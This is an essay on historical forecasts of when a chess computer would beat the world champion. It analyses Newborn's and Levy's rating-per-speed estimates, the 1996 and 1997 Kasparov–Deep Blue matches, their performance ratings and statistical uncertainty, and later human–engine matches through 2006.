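Newborn's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue: Computer Chess Comes of Age* came out in January 1997, between the two matches. It covers 50 years of computer chess, ending with Kasparov's victory in 1996, and gives the moves of many important games. It also includes a curve relating ratings to the number of positions searched. Newborn observed that this curve implied an almost straight line between rating and search depth up to about 2500, which was 300 points below Kasparov's rating. This was more favourable than Thompson's experiments, in which the gains had begun to shrink above 2000. Newborn accepted that the line must eventually flatten as play approaches perfection, but thought it was an open question how quickly this would happen.

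According to Gougher (1998), in *Crafting Nonhuman Champions*, Newborn argued in the 1997 book that computers would inevitably overwhelm the best human player. Gougher found the case convincing but said the book was badly timed, because it went to press before the Deep Blue victory it predicted. To Gougher, a year later, it read like something from a time when that was still "a bold prediction". Gougher mentions no date for the predicted victory, and predicting that a computer will eventually win is much safer than predicting that it will win by 1986.

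John McCarthy, who had bet against Levy in 1968, reviewed the book for *Science* in June 1997 in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997). He called it an accurate history of tournament chess, but complained that it ignored research that used chess to study intelligence. He mainly criticized the field, which he thought had substituted computing power for thought. People concentrate on a few promising moves and often analyse the two sides of the board separately, while the leading programs examined nearly everything. McCarthy believed that champion-level play was possible with enormously less computation than Deep Blue used. If he was right, a forecast based on speed could give too late a date, because someone might find a better method before hardware was fast enough.

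### Newborn's estimate of May 1997

Newborn gave his clearest numerical estimate in an interview with Comeau just before the rematch. He said that Deep Blue was now twice as fast and that doubling its speed "probably adds at least 60 rating points to its playing strength". He put the 1996 machine at 2700 and Kasparov at around 2800. His figure for Deep Blue was slightly high, since scoring two points out of six against a player rated 2800 gives a performance rating of 2680.

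His numbers put the new machine at 2760, or 40 points behind. Its expected score over six games was

6 / (1 + 10^(40/400)) ≈ 2.7 points.

That made Kasparov a slight favourite. If 40 per cent of games were drawn, Deep Blue had about a 26 per cent chance of winning the match and a 19 per cent chance of tying it. Newborn's rule from the 1970s, which added 100 points for the doubling, would have made the two exactly level.

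The 60 points were a minimum and covered only the extra speed. Newborn also mentioned that the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin was helping IBM improve the program's chess knowledge and openings. He expected Kasparov to be tougher too, having won several strong tournaments and learned from the first match. Newborn gave no figure for Benjamin's help or Kasparov's improvement.

### Starting from Deep Thought II

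A single doubling is not much of a test of the doubling rule, because most of the 2760 comes from the 1996 result. A longer test can start with the ACM report on the 1991 tournament, which lists Deep Thought II at 5 million positions a second with a rating of "2550+". The 1997 machine was 40 times as fast, or 5.3 doublings:

2550 + 60 × log₂(200/5) ≈ 2870.

This puts Deep Blue at 2870, 70 points above Kasparov's 2800, but the two ratings are almost certainly on different scales. Kasparov's is a FIDE rating, while Deep Blue's is based on a 2550 for Deep Thought, whose official USCF rating in 1988 was 2551. Under today's conversion, 2870 USCF is about 2793 FIDE, which makes the players practically equal.

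| Points per doubling | USCF rating at 200 million positions a second | FIDE equivalent | Expected points in six games against 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2816 | 2741 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 2869 | 2793 | 2.9 |
| 70 | 2922 | 2846 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3082 | 3002 | 4.6 |

Levy and Newborn's range of 50 to 70 runs from a narrow Kasparov victory to a narrow Deep Blue victory.

The starting rating is also doubtful. Deep Thought II had 24 chess processors, while the version that played in the previous year's tournament had two. A rating so close to the 1988 figure probably came from a slower machine. If that machine ran at an eighth of the speed, the calculation omits three doublings of speed, which at 60 points each would raise the 1997 estimate from 2870 to 3050.

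To estimate a date, a forecaster in 1991 would also have had to guess how quickly the hardware would improve. At 60 rating points per doubling of speed, Deep Thought II needed about 5.4 doublings to match Kasparov on the American scale. It would do so in 1997 if its speed doubled every year, in about 2000 if every 18 months, and in 2002 if every two years.

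## How the forecasts compare with Deep Blue's results

### The two matches

Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a game at normal tournament speed when it won the opening game of its match with Kasparov in Philadelphia on 10 February 1996. The program Chess Genius had beaten him in 1994, but in rapid chess, where players have much less time. Kasparov won the Philadelphia match 4–2. In the rematch, played in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, he won the first game but lost the match 3½–2½.

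| Game | Philadelphia, 1996 | New York, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue won | Kasparov won |
| 2 | Kasparov won | Deep Blue won |
| 3 | Draw | Draw |
| 4 | Draw | Draw |
| 5 | Kasparov won | Draw |
| 6 | Kasparov won | Deep Blue won |
| Deep Blue's score | 2 out of 6 | 3½ out of 6 |

Newborn (2011) points out in *Beyond Deep Blue* that the first match was closer than its score suggests. It was level after four games, and in the fifth Kasparov offered a draw on move 23, even though Deep Blue rated its own position as slightly worse. IBM's team had to decide, but discussed the offer for so long that Deep Blue played its next move, which declined the draw, and Kasparov went on to win.

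Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points again in 1997, according to Schaeffer and Plaat. A 4–2 score corresponds to a rating gap of about 120 points. If 40 per cent of games are drawn, a player that far behind has about an 8 per cent chance of winning a six-game match. Newborn's figures put Deep Blue only 40 points behind, which gave it a 26 per cent chance.

### Disputes over the rematch

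Kasparov complained that he had no recent Deep Blue games to study, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his. The team replied that the machine had only played practice games against grandmasters working with IBM. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, lists ways to disguise the computer's strategy among the preparations. Newborn thought the secrecy hurt Kasparov less than Kasparov believed, because most of the program was unchanged. But Kasparov had found weaknesses in Deep Blue during the 1996 match, and a player may do better with a chance to prepare for an opponent. The 1997 score may therefore overstate how well Deep Blue would have done against people who knew its games.

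Kasparov prepared for the way he expected Deep Blue to play, planning to avoid early confrontations and slowly outmanoeuvre it. The plan worked in the first game. In the second, Deep Blue played the kind of patient positional chess that computers were supposed to play badly, and Kasparov resigned. Analysts soon found that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape.

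Kasparov hinted that a person had helped the machine, because he could not understand how it had found one subtle bishop move and then missed the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat had a simpler explanation. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, and its search could reach everything it needed to see, but the drawing line was slightly too deep. Chabris reported in *Brave New Chess World* that the appeals committee and almost all independent observers rejected the accusation. Newborn also rejects it, but he headed the match officials and so had a stake in the question.

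The last game was over in 19 moves. Kasparov chose an opening he rarely played and on move seven advanced a pawn to h6, which allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a crushing attack. His spokesman said at the time that he had mixed up the order of his moves. Kasparov later said, in a quote in Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, that he had known about the sacrifice but expected the computer to retreat the knight, since machines did not give up a piece unless they could calculate a concrete return. But the sacrifice was in Deep Blue's opening book, its store of prepared moves, so the machine did not need to find it by searching.

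On either account, the deciding game was a poor test of how much search speed had improved the machine's play. The win is still evidence of Deep Blue's strength, since grandmasters also win with moves prepared at home. But Kasparov was unlikely to allow the same sacrifice again, and another match would have shown how well Deep Blue played without it.

Kasparov asked for a rematch of ten games over 20 days that autumn, with an independent organiser and ten of Deep Blue's games to study beforehand. IBM had been both his opponent and the sponsor paying the officials. The company declined and retired the machine. Newborn suspected that IBM thought the risk of bad publicity outweighed the benefit of beating Kasparov again. Hsu later left IBM and approached Kasparov about playing a new machine, but no match took place.

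### How far off the forecasts were

With the 1997 match as the date on which a computer beat the champion, the errors are as follows.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 1981 (published 1982) | late 1986 | about 10 years early |
| Valvo | 1981 | late 1991 | about 5 years early |
| The Spracklens | 1981 | late 1996 | about 6 months early |
| Thompson | 1981 | after 2001 | more than 4 years late |
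| Levy's chart | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Edmonton survey, median | 1989 | about 2000 | about 3 years late |
| Edmonton survey, mean without "never" | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Hsu, in the survey | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Kaufman, in the survey | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Levy's own answer | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

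Newborn expected a computer to beat the world champion in five years, but it took fifteen and a half. Levy's chart and the survey's median were each off by three years, in opposite directions, but the chart dates from 1986, eleven years before the match, and the survey from only eight years before. The Spracklens came closest, though this may have been luck, since the guesses at the 1981 tournament varied so widely that one of them was likely to be close to the right year.

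Some people who came close on the date were wrong about other things. In the 1993 discussion started by Phelps and Whitley, Paul Hsieh guessed about 1996, but he expected the winner to be a commercial program on better hardware and was willing to bet against Deep Thought and Deep Blue. The reader who had guessed 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match was right about the game but 23 years late on the match. Another reader, Steven Edwards, had won a $50 bet that a program would reach a USCF rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He then staked his winnings on a program reaching world-champion status, by rating or in a match, by the end of 1995. Deep Blue won its match about 16 months after that deadline.

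Levy's chart projected when the ratings would be equal, not when a program would win a match, so checking it requires a rating for Deep Blue.

### Deep Blue's performance ratings

The only games that the 1996 and 1997 machines played against a champion were the six in each match. If Kasparov's rating was 2800 both times, Deep Blue's performance ratings were

1996: 2800 + 400 × log₁₀(2/4) ≈ 2680

1997: 2800 + 400 × log₁₀(3.5/2.5) ≈ 2858.

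Published ratings for Kasparov change these figures only a little. The game records in JBNielsen's *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches* list him at 2785 in 1996, which would make Deep Blue's performance 2665. Schaeffer and Plaat put him at 2820 in 1997, which would make Deep Blue's performance that year 2878. In his 2011 book, Newborn put Kasparov at about 2850 for both matches and concluded that Deep Blue had played just above 2700 in the first and at Kasparov's level in the second.

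The small number of games matters far more. In 1997 Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one. Its average score was 0.58 per game, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.14. Near an even score, a difference of 0.01 in expected score corresponds to about seven rating points, so the standard error of the performance rating is about 100 points. A rough 95 per cent range extends two standard errors either side of the rating, from about 2660 to 3060. The same calculation for 1996 gives a standard error of about 120 points.

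A single game could change the result substantially. If Kasparov had either taken the draw in the second game of the rematch or drawn the last game, the match would have ended 3–3 and Deep Blue's performance rating would have been 2800. In 1996, a draw in the fifth game would have raised Deep Blue's rating from 2680 to 2742. The ten-game match that Kasparov proposed would have reduced the standard error of the 1997 machine's rating from 100 points to about 60, if IBM had left the program unchanged.

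Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess in the rematch but failed to convert his chances. They did not think the result made Deep Blue the better player, and they thought it had yet to show that it could beat other top grandmasters. They suggested that Karpov's positional style might trouble it. The performance rating alone can't show which player was better, because a score of 3½–2½ is quite likely between equal players.

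### Speed, years and Levy's review

Two forecasting formulas can be compared with the results of both matches. The first starts from Deep Thought II's rating of 2550 and adds 60 points for each doubling of speed. The second starts from Belle's 1983 rating of 2250 and adds 45.4 points a year. Both starting ratings are on the American scale, so the table also gives FIDE equivalents under the current conversion.

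| | 1996 | 1997 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance against a 2800 player | 2680 | 2858 | 178 |
| Estimate from speed, USCF | 2809 | 2869 | 60 |
| Estimate from speed, FIDE equivalent | 2735 | 2793 | 58 |
| Estimate from yearly trend, USCF | 2841 | 2886 | 45 |
| Estimate from yearly trend, FIDE equivalent | 2765 | 2810 | 45 |

Without the conversion, the estimate from speed is 11 points away from the 1997 result but about 130 points too high for the 1996 machine, which ran at half the speed. Converting the ratings spreads the error more evenly, with the estimate 55 points too high in 1996 and 65 points too low in 1997. The yearly trend has a similar problem, and neither method can explain a rise of 178 points in 15 months.

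Chance could explain much of the difference between Deep Blue's two performance ratings. The standard error of that difference is about 155 points, so a true improvement of either 60 or 300 points would be consistent with the results. IBM also improved more than Deep Blue's speed between the matches. Campbell recalled in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that the team had built much more chess knowledge into the hardware, so that Kasparov "wasn't able to use the same tricks".

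JBNielsen, a chess programming hobbyist, tried to measure the improvement from the moves. He used a later program, Rybka 4, to look for mistakes in all 12 games, at 30 seconds a move. Deep Blue's average rating rose 124 points, from 2713 in the first match to 2837 in the second, while Kasparov's stayed at about 2660. JBNielsen warned readers not to take the experiment too seriously. The method rates Kasparov below Deep Blue in the match he won 4–2, and it doesn't account for his resignation in a drawn position. The estimates of improvement may be more useful than the ratings, since the same program analysed both matches, and they support the view that Deep Blue improved by more than its extra speed would predict.

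In 2011 Newborn went back from 60 points per doubling of speed to about 100, his figure from the 1970s. He used it to argue that Deep Blue could have been stronger still. Its programmers had made it move faster than necessary because it had lost earlier games on time, and he reasoned that taking twice as long over each move should help as much as doubling its speed.

Soon after the rematch, Levy (1997) reviewed over two decades of forecasts in *Crystal Balls: The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* to see who had been nearly right and by what margin. He compared these educated guesses with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions searched per second and the other from improvement per year. He also asked whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov. He concluded that it clearly belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand, but did not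 rank it above Kasparov. This was a cautious reading of a match that Deep Blue had won, and six games could hardly support a more precise one. It was also a large change for Levy, whose own guess in 1989 had been 2014.

### When machines became clearly stronger

For several years after Deep Blue's retirement, the best programs could only draw matches with the best players. In October 2002 Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title two years earlier, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in early 2003 and 2–2 with another version of Fritz that November. Each side scored nine points over the 18 games, so the estimated rating difference is zero, with a standard error of about 55 points. Kramnik had been able to practise against a copy of the program for months, an opportunity Kasparov did not have with Deep Blue in 1997.

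These programs ran on ordinary commercial computers. Deep Junior examined about 3 million positions a second, which made it six doublings slower than Deep Blue. At 60 rating points per doubling, it should have been about 360 points weaker, at roughly 2500, and Kasparov should have beaten it easily. Better programming, which the doubling rule leaves out, had made up the difference.

The balance shifted towards computers in 2005, when the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½. Newborn thought this was perhaps the first major match in which a computer had thoroughly beaten a top grandmaster. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) reports that Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in Bonn between 25 November and 5 December 2006. He drew four games and lost two, one of them by overlooking checkmate on the next move. Kasparov had beaten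 Deep Blue by the same score in 1996, and the 2006 result alone would not prove much, but by then few people were surprised. The Washington Times (2006) observed that even near-perfect play had only brought Kramnik draws, and that people had already accepted that machines had a clear edge.

Newborn saw no point in further matches of this kind. "The science is done," he told The New York Times, in a comment quoted by Engadget.

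If Kasparov had drawn either of the games he lost in 1997, and IBM had still stopped there, Kramnik would have been the first reigning champion to lose a match to a computer, in 2006. Levy's chart would then have been 12 years early, the survey's median six years early and its mean one year early. Levy's forecast of 2014 would have been eight years late instead of 17, and Newborn's first forecast would have been off by 20 years.

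AI Impacts also dates the crossover to 2006, but bases the date on ratings. That year Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. Another AI Impacts page, *Historic trends in chess AI*, calls the 1997 match the point at which chess programs became superhuman. On the page that gives the 2006 date, AI Impacts explicitly rejects this view because winning a match does not prove that the winner has the higher rating.

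The 2006 date is uncertain because it compares ratings from two different scales. The Swedish association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware, while Kasparov earned his rating against people, so the two numbers are not interchangeable, just as USCF and FIDE ratings are not. The best program on the Swedish list had reached 3558 by July 2020, a rise of about 47 points a year since 2006. At that rate, a 100-point difference between the scales would move the crossover by about two years. Match results suggest that the date is not far off, since matches between people and computers were level in 2002 and 2003 and computers won heavily in 2005 and 2006.

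The steady rise on the Swedish list is very close to the 45 points a year in the reconstruction of Levy's chart, although the two use different scales. *An analysis of games played in world computer chess championships* (Newborn, 2020) studied how more than 700 games between programs had ended and presented data on the rise in the top engines' ratings. Our World in Data (2024) has a similar series for 1985 to 2023, also drawn mainly from the Swedish list. Taken literally, a rating of 3558 would mean that a 2850-rated human should score about one draw in 30 games. No one has tested that prediction in a serious match, and a rating earned almost entirely against other programs cannot show whether it is right.
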